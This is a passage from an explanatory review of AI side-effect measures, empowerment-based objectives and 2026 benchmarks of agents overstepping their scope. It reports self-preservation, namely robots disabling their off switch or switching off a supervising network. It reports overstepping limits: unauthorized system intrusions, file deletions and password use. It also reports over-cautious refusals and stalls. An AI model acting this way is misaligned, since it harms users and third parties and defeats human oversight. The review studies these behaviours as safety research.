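Richens and colleagues also describe two cases that cause problems for both approaches. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The cases have the same causal structure, but intuitively Alice harms Bob only in the first. If we compare Alice's act with what Eve would have done, Alice does no harm in either case. Under a boundary rule, she does wrong in both unless Bob consented. To match intuition in both cases, Richens and colleagues ignore Alice's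 effect on Eve in the theft and include it in the shooting, so somebody has to decide which effects are relevant.

Lakin's proposal might still help supply the safe baseline that Lindner and colleagues want for an AI that drives a car. An AI that has agreed to drive has a duty to keep the car on the road, so the baseline would be careful driving. The AI could then no longer excuse spilled coffee on the grounds that, if it had done nothing, the car would have crashed and the coffee would have spilled anyway. The designer would still have to specify what careful driving is.

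## What changes when an AI protects other people's options instead of its own?

Suppose a robot locks Ana in her flat and keeps the key, so she can't leave. The robot can unlock the door at any time, so its relative reachability penalty is zero if there is no discounting. AUP may not penalize it much either, because the robot can still achieve its own auxiliary goals about as well as before.

This is why Heitzig and Potham criticize impact measures for protecting the agent's own options, as does *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), which is about growing groups of AI agents, contrasts the options that AUP protects with a human supervisor's options to intervene. The criticism goes back at least to *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), which noted that work on side effects considered only the agent's own future abilities.

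An agent's options are often a reasonable proxy for people's options. Once a vase is broken, neither the agent nor people can put flowers in it. The proxy fails when people and the agent have different abilities or needs. For example, a robot that doesn't eat may keep nearly all its options when people run out of food.

### Empowerment

One way to count a person's options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the capacity of the channel from a person's actions to later states:

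empowerment = the largest value of I(a; s′) over all ways of choosing a

Here a is an action or a sequence of actions, s′ is the state that follows, and I is their mutual information in bits.

Suppose Ana has four buttons, each of which opens a different door. If she presses them equally often, her choice determines which of four equally likely outcomes occurs, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the buttons open the same door, she has only three distinguishable outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a machine opens a random door whichever button she presses, her empowerment is 0 bits, because her choice no longer affects which door opens, even though all four still can.

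Capacity is hard to compute, so researchers often use effective empowerment, which uses the person's actual behavior instead of the behavior that would give the maximum. If Ana always presses the first button, her effective empowerment is 0 bits, even though her capacity is still 2 bits.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the idea to train a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They took code that people had written and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. Each training example ended just before the continuation's joint probability fell below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the example includes the first three, with a joint probability of 0.77.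 Adding the fourth would reduce it to 0.23.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. This is good evidence that an assistant can help people without knowing their goals. But the participants wanted help, and the study didn't measure effects on anyone else.

Yang and colleagues tested how empowering one person affects a bystander. In their gridworlds, a user and a bystander walk to randomly placed goals, and boxes can block their way. An assistant that can move boxes learns to maximize the user's effective empowerment. The researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The trained assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated environments,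 depending on the conditions.

The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more damage. An agent that protects people's options therefore has to consider the options of everyone it affects, not just its user. How much the bystander has lost also depends on which reference assistant is used as the baseline.

### Agents that consider whoever comes next

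Alamdari and colleagues designed considerate agents, which earn extra reward for how well others can expect to do afterwards. Depending on the version, the extra reward is based on the average of the values that others might have, on the worst of them, or only on how far each has fallen since the start.

How the agent weighs the others' interests affects what it does. In one example, it plays with a doll and then leaves it for somebody else. If it maximizes the average outcome for the others, it leaves the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the worst outcome, it leaves the doll where the longest walk to it is as short as possible. If it only avoids making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make one agent's walk longer.

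Without discounting, the simplest form of the future-task bonus is a special case of this reward in which every value function is the agent's own.

In the main experiment, two agents each had to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in a locked factory and leave. There was only one key, and each step cost 1 point. The first agent learned its behaviour, while the second followed fixed rules and waited for the key if it had to. The results depended on how much weight the first agent gave to the second agent's reward:

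| Weight | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key before leaving | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points is enough to make it return the key. An agent that protected only its own options would have no reason to do so. With a weight above 1, the first agent gives up 8 points to save the second agent 8, which doesn't improve their total.

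A version that Alamdari and colleagues describe again in 2024 gives the AI a bonus based on which activities other people can still start. In their example, a robot chef shares a kitchen with students and shouldn't finish the milk if others might need it. Suppose the students are equally likely to want to make any of four dishes, two of which need milk. If the robot uses all the milk, its bonus falls by half.

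These methods depend on knowing what others might value, and Alamdari and colleagues don't explain how to obtain realistic values. They also point out that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, and that an agent might delay finishing its task to avoid a bad final score. They prove that the best policy finishes the task if future rewards aren't discounted, every step carries a penalty, and finishing is always possible.

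### A score for everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI with no task of its own beyond increasing people's power and sharing it out fairly. In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham published a revised objective and derived most of its form from explicit axioms. It starts with what one person can achieve:

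C(g) = 1 if goal g already holds, and otherwise γ · (the expected value of C(g) one step later)

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

A goal is a set of states that a person might want, such as all those in which Ana is in the park. For each goal g, the robot uses a model of human behaviour to predict what Ana would do if she had that goal, without guessing which one she actually has. C(g) is the discounted probability that she would succeed. This resembles reachability, except that it assumes Ana acts as she plausibly would, with mistakes and limited knowledge, rather than following the best possible policy.

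Ignoring discounting, a person who can choose among four certain outcomes has 2 bits of power, the same as her empowerment. The exponent ζ, which is greater than 1, makes reliable options count for more. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, is worth log₂(4 · 0.5²), or 0 bits.

The objective then combines everyone's power:

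P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all people

The parameter ξ controls how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If ξ = 1 and Ana and Ben have 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so P is 0. If the robot takes Ana's only bit, her term rises to 1 and P becomes negative however much power Ben gains, so no benefit to Ben can compensate for taking Ana's last choice.

This protection weakens as the number of people grows. With ξ = 1, large enough gains for two people who had 1 bit each would outweigh Ana's loss. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains for k such people can never outweigh it if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Guaranteeing Ana this protection against gains for 8 billion people would require a ξ of about 33. People with more power have less influence on the sum. If everyone else already had 10 bits, more than 512 of them would have to gain to outweigh Ana's loss at ξ = 1, however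 large their gains.

Finally, the objective combines P across time and possible futures, with extra weight on periods and outcomes in which people have little power. The robot favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the top-scoring one, because the formula may have missed something important about power.

### What such a robot would do

One of several predictions Heitzig and Potham derive from simple models is that the robot wouldn't overwhelm people with choices. The best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably a person picks the option that suits her goal. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

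The robot would also ask people to confirm their instructions. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, her C for the outcome she wants is about 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96. Asking for a second lowers it slightly, because of the delay and the risk of a mistaken refusal, so the robot asks once and then obeys.

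How the robot treats its off switch is more worrying. In one simulation, its help raises a person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it leaves its pause button working if the chance that she will press it at any step is below about 1 in 11. The more the robot helps her, the lower that threshold becomes. It disables a button that would destroy it unless she is very unlikely to press it. Destroying the robot would permanently end its help, so protecting itself counts as protecting her power. AUP instead penalizes an agent for disabling its off switch.

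The objective doesn't limit the robot's own power either. The robot might do research and share all its results, including some that only it could understand and use. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham argue that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they increase people's total power as the formula measures it.

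The experimental evidence is limited. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the room. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot shares power among people. The 2026 paper adds proofs but no new experiment, and both papers include a call for independent attempts to find flaws.

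### Harms that a boundary rule misses

Protecting people's power addresses some of the largest gaps in boundary respect. If an AI bought all the farmland and let people starve, or stopped maintaining the systems that keep people alive, those people could achieve very few goals, so their power would fall. To discourage the AI from making people depend on it, Heitzig and Potham suggest that it plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down at each step.

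Locking Ana in her flat would lower her power too. But a measure of her power misses some acts that a boundary rule covers, because they do little to reduce what she can achieve afterwards. For example, a robot might lift her arm once against her will, or scan her brain and never use what it learns.

Both approaches can fail to catch persuasion. The formula measures what Ana could achieve under each possible goal, regardless of which goal she has. If an AI talked her out of becoming a doctor and into becoming a dancer, her power would stay the same as long as she was as able to do either as before. It would fall only if the AI also made her worse at pursuing her goals.

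### One option swapped for another

A more basic objection to empowerment is that a new option can hide the loss of an old one, as when an agent replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. Krakovna and colleagues raised this objection about the agent's own options.

The objection also applies when the options belong to people. Suppose Ana can reliably reach four places: a park, a library, a swimming pool and her sister's house. A robot closes the road to her sister's house and opens one to a shopping centre. Ana has 2 bits of power both before and after the change. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives this result by design, because one of their axioms requires power to depend only on how well a person can achieve goals, not on which goals she can achieve.

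Checking each place separately would reveal the loss. If the five places are equally likely goals, each worth 1 when Ana can reach it, the considerate agent that maximizes the average scores 4/5 in both cases. For the version that penalizes only decreases, the score falls from 4/5 to 3/5, because gaining the shopping centre doesn't make up for losing the sister's house. But this version compares the result with the starting state, so the agent would have a reason to stop the sister from moving away, just as it had a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

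Counting options also gives too much weight to trivial ones. Suppose the robot gives Ana a lamp with 1,024 colours and then confines her to the library. If each colour counts as a separate goal, her power rises from 2 bits to 10. Giving her the lamp and leaving her free would raise it to 12, so a robot that maximized people's power would confine her only if it couldn't do both or if confining her gave somebody else more power.

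Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the score. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. That wouldn't solve the lamp problem, since a detailed enough model of the world would still have a separate state for each colour.

### Power that people don't want

Under this objective, more power is always better, and the people with the least power get the most weight. Suppose a hermit has given up nearly everything and has 1 bit of power left. With ξ = 1, giving the hermit another bit reduces the sum in the formula for P 512 times as much as giving one to somebody who already has 10. A robot would therefore have a strong reason to press money, tools and connections on the hermit, the person least likely to want them.

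Parts of Heitzig and Potham's account are relevant to this objection, though they don't answer it directly. They expect the robot to limit the number of choices it offers, follow instructions and get out of people's way. The formula also favours offers over force. If one of the hermit's possible goals is to live without the robot's gifts, forcing gifts on the hermit would make that goal impossible, while offering them would not.

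This doesn't help somebody who wants the option itself removed. A gambler may ask every casino in town to turn her away. The robot would count the ban as a loss of power unless it expected gambling to reduce her power even more later. Heitzig and Potham predict that it would withhold the means of self-harm from people likely to use them. But it would base that decision on its forecast of their behaviour, and a request like the gambler's would matter only as evidence for that forecast.

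Heitzig and Potham also suggest a less intrusive use of the formula, which is to forbid the robot from reducing people's power while it works on something else. The robot would then have no reason to press anything on the hermit. But it could close the road to Ana's sister whenever that helped with its task, as long as it opened another road somewhere.

Their other suggestion is to let the robot learn what people want and give more weight to the goals they probably have. Ana's sister would then count for more than a shade of lamplight, and the hermit's unwanted money would count for little. But the robot would have to infer people's goals, which the two researchers had set out to avoid because goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them.

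## What do tests of current AI agents show about side effects and overstepped limits?

Many of today's AI agents are language models that read email, edit files and run commands. Researchers don't compute relative reachability or infiltration for them. Exact relative reachability is impractical because even twenty files that can each be present or deleted make about a million states, and an ordinary laptop holds far more than twenty files. Computing infiltration would require a detailed probabilistic model of everyone the agent affects.

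Benchmarks from 2026 measure practical stand-ins for impact and boundary violations. Some test for unrequested, harmful changes to files and records, which is close to impact. Others test for actions the user didn't authorize, which is closer to boundary violations. But the scope a user authorizes is not the same as a boundary defined by a Markov blanket. If Ana tells an assistant to forward an email in which Ben confided in her, the assistant stays within its scope even though Ben might object. If it adds an unrequested note to Ana's to-do list, it exceeds its scope, but the note reaches her only through her eyes, so infiltration is zero.

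The gridworld tests compared agents with different penalties, but the agents in these benchmarks have none. The results therefore show how often ordinary agents cause side effects or overstep limits, not how well either rule would prevent it. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones available in December 2026.

### Finishing the task and doing something extra

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the changes the user has authorized. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the agent met the goal, and flags any change that isn't on the list. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software fault. The agent may answer the email, but the user hasn't asked it to change the company's internal ticket about the same fault.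 Four of the eleven models tested commented on the ticket anyway.

Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the goal.

The 12.8% figure depends heavily on 45 tasks that are ambiguous by design. In one of them, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The agent should ask which one the user means, so SABench counts any change the agent makes before asking as a violation. It also counts the goal of these tasks as met no matter what the agent does. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change.

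Unauthorized changes were much more common in failed runs. The published counts imply that agents made them in 85 of the 239 failed runs on unambiguous tasks, or about 36%. Sometimes a single mistake causes both the failure and the unauthorized change, as when an agent emails its reply to the wrong person.

Success rates were a poor predictor of which models would overstep. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%.

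People don't always agree on what a request authorizes. Three annotators judged 106 possible actions without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority judgment matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of those.

In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents caused damage, rather than whether they acted without permission. They had language models slightly reword ordinary programming tasks to leave more to the agent's judgement, and write a test for one specific harm in each task. For example, a user wants a script that appends one file to another and can run again without adding the same text twice. An agent can meet that requirement by emptying the second file, which the user never asked it to change.

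Chen and colleagues gave 150 such tasks to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks. They completed 58.2% while causing the harm and only 37.0% without causing it. Even the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed fewer than half of the tasks safely.

Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already succeeded and caused harm, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. Stronger models repeated many of the weaker models' mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 84% of a sample of 25 tasks as valid, so some of the harms are debatable.

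### Do damage and overreach occur together?

Overstepped limits and side effects often occur together, although none of these benchmarks scores them separately. In SABench, 169 of the 337 runs with unauthorized changes had effects that people outside the workspace could see, such as an email to a customer. *Small agents should know what their tools do* classifies both sending an email and deleting data as destructive, because the sender can't take an email back after the recipients have read it. An unrequested email to a customer is therefore both an overreach and an irreversible change. An unrequested comment on an internal ticket is also an overreach, but somebody can usually delete it.

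The harms in VeriHarm-Bench overlap in a similar way. Chen and colleagues label 51.3% of their tasks as involving deletion and 58.0% as involving targets outside the task's scope. Since 10% of the tasks have no label, at least 19.3% must have both labels. The labels come from matching keywords in short summaries, so they are only a rough guide.

An agent can also overstep without changing anything. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four coding products with six language models on 500 scenarios, for about 7,500 runs. They counted unauthorized changes, such as deleting the only copy of a set of passwords while tidying a folder, and unauthorized reading of sensitive files. In one run, an agent that had to install a program searched the user's saved commands for a database password and used it. Reading the password removed no options, so relative reachability would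 miss that step, just as it missed the copying of Ana's medical records. AUP might penalize the agent for the access it gained.

Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, studied agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses at the owner's request. They ran eight models on 30 tasks, with and without a stated limit on what the agent could do. When there was a limit, the agents overstepped it in 558 of 1,440 runs (about 39%). The rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 66%.

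Agents could complete these tasks only by overstepping the limit. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound on how often agents would overstep it if they also had a permitted way to reach the same goal.

Checking only the agents' final answers would have revealed 227 of the 558 violations. A language model that read the full record of each run found the other 331. In 46 of those, the agent got the answer through a forbidden action but never submitted it. In others, the forbidden action failed, so the agent may have changed nothing. The final state may not show the violation, as with the override of Ana's arm.

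The model that read the records also flagged some runs that contained no violation. A human expert reviewed a sample of 50 flagged runs and confirmed 36. VeriHarm-Bench is likely to miss violations of this kind because it checks only the final state of the files and settings. If an agent gives everyone access to a private folder and later restores the restriction, the test records no violation.

### Entering real systems

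The most serious cases came from tests that accidentally reached real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models.

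Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The four incidents exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported separately. The testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

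A boundary rule would have flagged all four incidents if it treated an organization's computers as part of the organization, since none of the organizations had consented. Relative reachability would have flagged only lasting losses. AUP might have penalized the models for gaining access that let them do more. But boundary rules and impact measures both depend on what the agent believes about the world. A model that wrongly thought the organizations were simulated could conclude that it wasn't crossing anyone's boundary and that none of its changes would matter outside the test.

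### Do clear instructions remove the problem?

Clear instructions help, but how much they help varies greatly between tests. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of 76 scenarios, identical except that one included a passage spelling out what the user allowed. They tested both versions in Claude Code, one of the four coding products, with three different language models:

| Language model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
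|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The effect was much smaller in the main set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the style of the request, the files and other details. With GLM-4.6, agents overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that stated no limits and in 11.8% of those that named what was out of scope, a difference that was not statistically significant. Qu and colleagues regard the result from the 76 scenarios as an upper bound because they chose those scenarios by hand. In one run from the main set, the agent deleted a file marked "do not delete" even though the request stated explicit limits.

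The product that ran the model made a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, another coding product. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands being more inclined to ask before it continues. OpenHands still completed more tasks across the three models that both products ran, 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code.

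The rates were probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the experimenters had switched off the prompts that ask the user to confirm an action and used a strict automatic judge. In a sample of 50 runs, the judge flagged 25, and human annotators agreed with it on 19 of those.

Agents also ignored direct instructions to check with the user. In SABench, every model was told to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that a small open model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and sends in one set of tests, despite instructions to confirm any irreversible action with the user. Training on good examples improved its behaviour, but the habit of confirming carried over only partly to tools it hadn't seen.

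In ScopeBench, stating a limit had a clear effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of the tasks without a limit and 9.4% with one. A perfectly obedient agent would have completed none with the limit in place. Opus overstepped the limit in 30% of runs, including runs in which it didn't finish the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer tasks without a limit (71.1%) but overstepped more often when given one, in 65.6% of runs. Writing the limit as a formal document instead of a casual message made no consistent difference.

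A safety instruction can cause a violation. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 44 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document, file-storage and messaging services. Some agents were given a list of rules, one of which was to ignore instructions embedded in emails and documents, since an attacker might have put them there. In one task, a legal document forbade anyone to amend the company's contracts until the company had notified its clients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the restriction, decided it was an embedded instruction that it had to ignore, and changed all five contracts. Even with the rule, the agent still had to judge which instructions carried real authority.

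### How often does caution become refusal?

An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so an agent can have a low rate of harm and still be useless. Li and colleagues therefore scored 24 of their tasks on a scale where harmful actions earn negative points, doing nothing earns zero, and completing the task safely earns up to one. Agents given instructions for using the services and the full list of rules took harmful actions in 7% to 33% of runs on these tasks, depending on the model and the product that ran it.

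The table gives the results for all six models in one product, OpenClaw. The last column is 100% minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Harmful action | Completed safely | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 48% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23% | 50% | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 23% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23% | 26% | 51% |

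GPT-5.4 did the least harm but also had the most runs with neither result. The last column includes runs where the agent tried and failed as well as runs where it refused. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to act in 39 runs, spread over 21 tasks, after a warning appeared that authentication was off in the simulated service. In a different product, it continued after the same warning.

Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the right action and then decided against it in 15 of 220 runs (6.8%). In one of these runs, the user had asked it to replace an old company name throughout a set of documents. The agent stopped to list the risks and asked how to proceed, though it completed the same task perfectly in another run.

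When Li and colleagues withheld both the rules and the instructions for using the services, agents in OpenClaw took harmful actions in at most 4% of runs. The agents also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks, mostly because they couldn't work out how to use the services. An agent with too large an impact penalty would likewise do little harm and complete few tasks.

Caution can also cause side effects. Li and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to restrict access to sensitive files. It did so, but also cut off public access to a draft blog post that the company had shared for comment.

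SABench estimates more directly how often caution keeps models from finishing a task. On unambiguous tasks, models asked an unnecessary question and left the task undone in 2.6% to 17.3% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked unnecessary questions most often and had the lowest rate of unauthorized changes, at 5.5%.

In a further experiment on 115 of the tasks, the experimenters told three models to stop and ask before contacting anyone outside the workspace or changing anything the user hadn't named:

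| Model | Unauthorized changes, before and after | Goals met, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% → 5.2% | 95.7% → 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% → 12.2% | 93.9% → 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% → 7.0% | 97.4% → 84.3% |

A milder instruction, to list all planned changes before making any, lowered the share of goals met by only 2 to 7 percentage points. But it clearly reduced unauthorized changes for only one of the three models, Qwen 3.5 Plus.

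Asking the user may reduce task completion less in practice than SABench's results suggest, because the benchmark doesn't simulate the user's reply. An agent that asks "Shall I send this to the client?" fails the task, even if a one-word answer would have let it finish.

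## Can the two be combined in one agent?

An agent can follow both rules, and it may then avoid harms that either rule alone would permit. Suppose the robot in the world with the vase and Ana has three routes to its goal. It can go through the vase, go past Ana and set her arm by a coin toss on the way, or take a detour. Relative reachability and infiltration give these acts the same scores as before.

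| Route | Task reward | Relative reachability | Infiltration | Reward minus impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.5 |
| Overriding Ana | 0.95 | 0 | 1 bit | 0.95 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0 | 0 bits | 0.8 |

If the robot has only an impact penalty, with a weight of 1, it overrides Ana for a score of 0.95. If its only rule is to keep infiltration below 0.1 bits, it breaks the vase for the full reward of 1. With both rules, it can't override Ana, and breaking the vase scores only 0.5, so it takes the detour for 0.8. The numbers are artificial, and the example shows only that each rule alone can fail where the two together succeed. If the detour were worth 0.4, even the robot with both rules would break the vase.

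### Constraint or penalty?

In this example the boundary rule is a constraint and the impact measure is a penalty. Nearly every useful task changes something, even if only by breaking eggs for an omelette, so a ban on all impact would stop the robot from working. A ban on overriding people would rule out far fewer tasks, since the robot can make the omelette without moving Ana's arm.

The designer could instead penalize the robot for each bit of infiltration. Here, any penalty above 0.15 points per bit makes the detour score higher than the override. But this threshold scales with the task rewards, so if every reward were ten times as large, the penalty would have to exceed 1.5 points per bit.

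*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) proves how large a penalty must be to replace a constraint. The paper is about training a neural network to put other people's welfare before its own task. At each step, some of the agent's options are permitted and the rest are forbidden. Suppose the value of each option can be anything from −M to M, and the agent subtracts a fixed penalty c from the value of every forbidden option. The agent is then certain to pick a permitted option if and only if c is greater than 2M.

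For example, suppose M is 1. In the worst case, the only permitted option is worth −1 and a forbidden one is worth 1. A penalty of 1.5 reduces the forbidden option to −0.5, which is still better than −1. A penalty of 2 produces a tie, and any larger penalty makes the permitted option better. If an option's value has no limit, no fixed penalty is enough.

Multiplying the value of forbidden options by a fraction doesn't work either. In the paper's simulation, when the value of a harmful action is halved, the agent still takes it for a one-off reward of more than 36 points. Cutting the value to a hundredth only raises that threshold to 3,391 points.

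A constraint doesn't need infinitely large numbers, though. The agent could map the values of forbidden options to between 0 and 1 and those of permitted options to between 1 and 2, keeping the order within each group. It would then choose as if the forbidden options didn't exist.

The proof covers a flat penalty for each forbidden act. A penalty per bit is weaker, because the penalty for a small violation is small. At 2.1 points per bit, the penalty for an act with an infiltration of 0.2 bits is only 0.42 points. A robot whose rewards range from −1 to 1 might still choose that act, although it exceeds the 0.1-bit limit.

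### A constraint has to look ahead

In the paper's simulated world, people ask the agent for water and must receive it within two steps. The water may be poisoned, and replacing it takes one step. Suppose the water is poisoned and two steps remain. If the agent spends the next step on its own task, it harms nobody immediately, but then it can only hand over poisoned water or miss the deadline.

The paper therefore grades each action by the least harm the agent can still guarantee after taking it. Working on its own task gets 0.2 out of 1 and replacing the water gets 1. A veto then blocks every action graded below 0.5, as long as at least one action reaches 0.5. A boundary constraint needs the same foresight, because one that checked only the next step might let a robot drive into a narrow corridor that it could leave only by pushing Ana aside.

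In the main water and speech experiments, agents with the veto caused no avoidable harm. But the designer had defined in advance which outcomes counted as harm, so the tests don't show that a veto can catch harms nobody has defined. The veto also covers more than a boundary rule does, because ignoring a thirsty person's request counts as harm and the agent therefore has a duty to help.

But the veto doesn't protect the agent's supervisor. In one simulation, the agent could switch off the network that supervised its training. When the reward for serving water was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task, the agent's best plan was to obey the veto and switch off the supervisor. AUP might help, since it also discourages an agent from disabling its off switch.

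### Goal and scope

Critch describes a similar structure in words. A "scoped consequentialist" agent has a goal and a scope, and it keeps both its reasoning and its actions within that scope as it pursues the goal. Ordinary consequentialism judges an action by its results alone, but this agent does so only within the limits of its job, as people expect of an electrician.

The outside world normally affects your home mostly through your own decisions, so you are the boundary between your home and an electrician. When you ask for a repair, you open that boundary only for the repair. The electrician may replace a socket, but may not come back later without permission to unplug your living room heater, even if that would prevent an electrical fault.

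The scope can be a little loose. If the electrician overhears you discussing a television series and jokes about it, they have done something outside the job, but you wouldn't complain to their employer.

Critch resists combining the goal and scope into one objective. Part of the reason may be that an agent can accept a penalty in exchange for a larger reward, which a strict limit wouldn't allow. A designer who knows the largest possible reward can prevent that trade with a large enough flat penalty, so this is an argument against badly chosen penalties more than against penalties in general.

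Critch's scope also limits what the worker thinks about, which is harder to express as a score because an agent has to consider a plan before it can score it. To work out the penalty for using your email account to ask your mother for wire cutters, the electrician would have to think about the account, your mother and what she would do next. A scope can keep the electrician from searching for such plans.

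This limit on thinking conflicts with the impact penalty. To notice that a ladder is about to knock over a vase, the electrician has to think about more than wiring. Relative reachability requires a much wider view, because it covers every state of the world. A combined agent therefore has to keep the means it uses within a narrow scope while considering a wide range of effects it might have. Looking this widely can itself be intrusive. For example, a robot that tries not to wake a sleeping child first has to find out that a child is asleep in the next room.

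### Ranking several objectives

Another design gives the agent several objectives in order of priority. Nayebi does this by adding up the agent's five scores, each multiplied by a weight, with the highest priority first:

α₁ · deference + α₂ · switch access + α₃ · truthfulness + α₄ · low impact + α₅ · task

Because this is a sum, the order of priority depends on the gaps between the weights. Suppose the task score lies between −B and B. Choosing a different action can then gain at most 2Bα₅ on the task, while an action with an impact of c loses cα₄. Low impact is certain to win if

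cα₄ > 2Bα₅

This is the same comparison as between c and 2M above. With B = 1, α₅ = 1 and α₄ = 20, avoiding impact takes priority over the task whenever the impact is above 0.1. Below that, a large enough task reward can still outweigh the impact. Raising α₄ to 200 lowers the threshold to 0.01 but doesn't remove it, so finite weights always leave some tolerance for small effects.

Nayebi's impact score averages how much the agent's action changes the expected value of each auxiliary reward. Suppose one reward is 1 if the vase is whole and another is 1 if the off switch works. An action that lowers the chance of a whole vase from 90% to 40% and doesn't affect the switch has an impact of (0.5 + 0)/2, or 0.25. With the weights above, the agent loses 5 points for this action, which is more than it could gain from the task.

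The deference score rewards the agent for proposing an action and waiting for a person's approval, so the robot would have to ask before taking any of the three routes. Ana could refuse to let it move her arm, but if the robot asked her employer instead, the employer could approve. The other scores might not penalize this, since the robot would have told no lies, left the off switch alone and done something it can undo. A designer could add a sixth score for infiltration and rank it above low impact, but Nayebi's theorems don't cover that version.

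The design does address one loophole in AUP, where an agent builds a helper that has no effective penalty. Nayebi requires every AI the agent creates to inherit all five scores.

Nayebi also proves that safety failures remain unlikely when the agent has learned its scores with small errors. For a single step, the limit on the chance of failure is proportional to the size of the errors. The version for many steps needs a condition that excludes most agents that plan ahead. It requires the margin by which low impact beats the task to exceed

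2 · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) · γ/(1 − γ)

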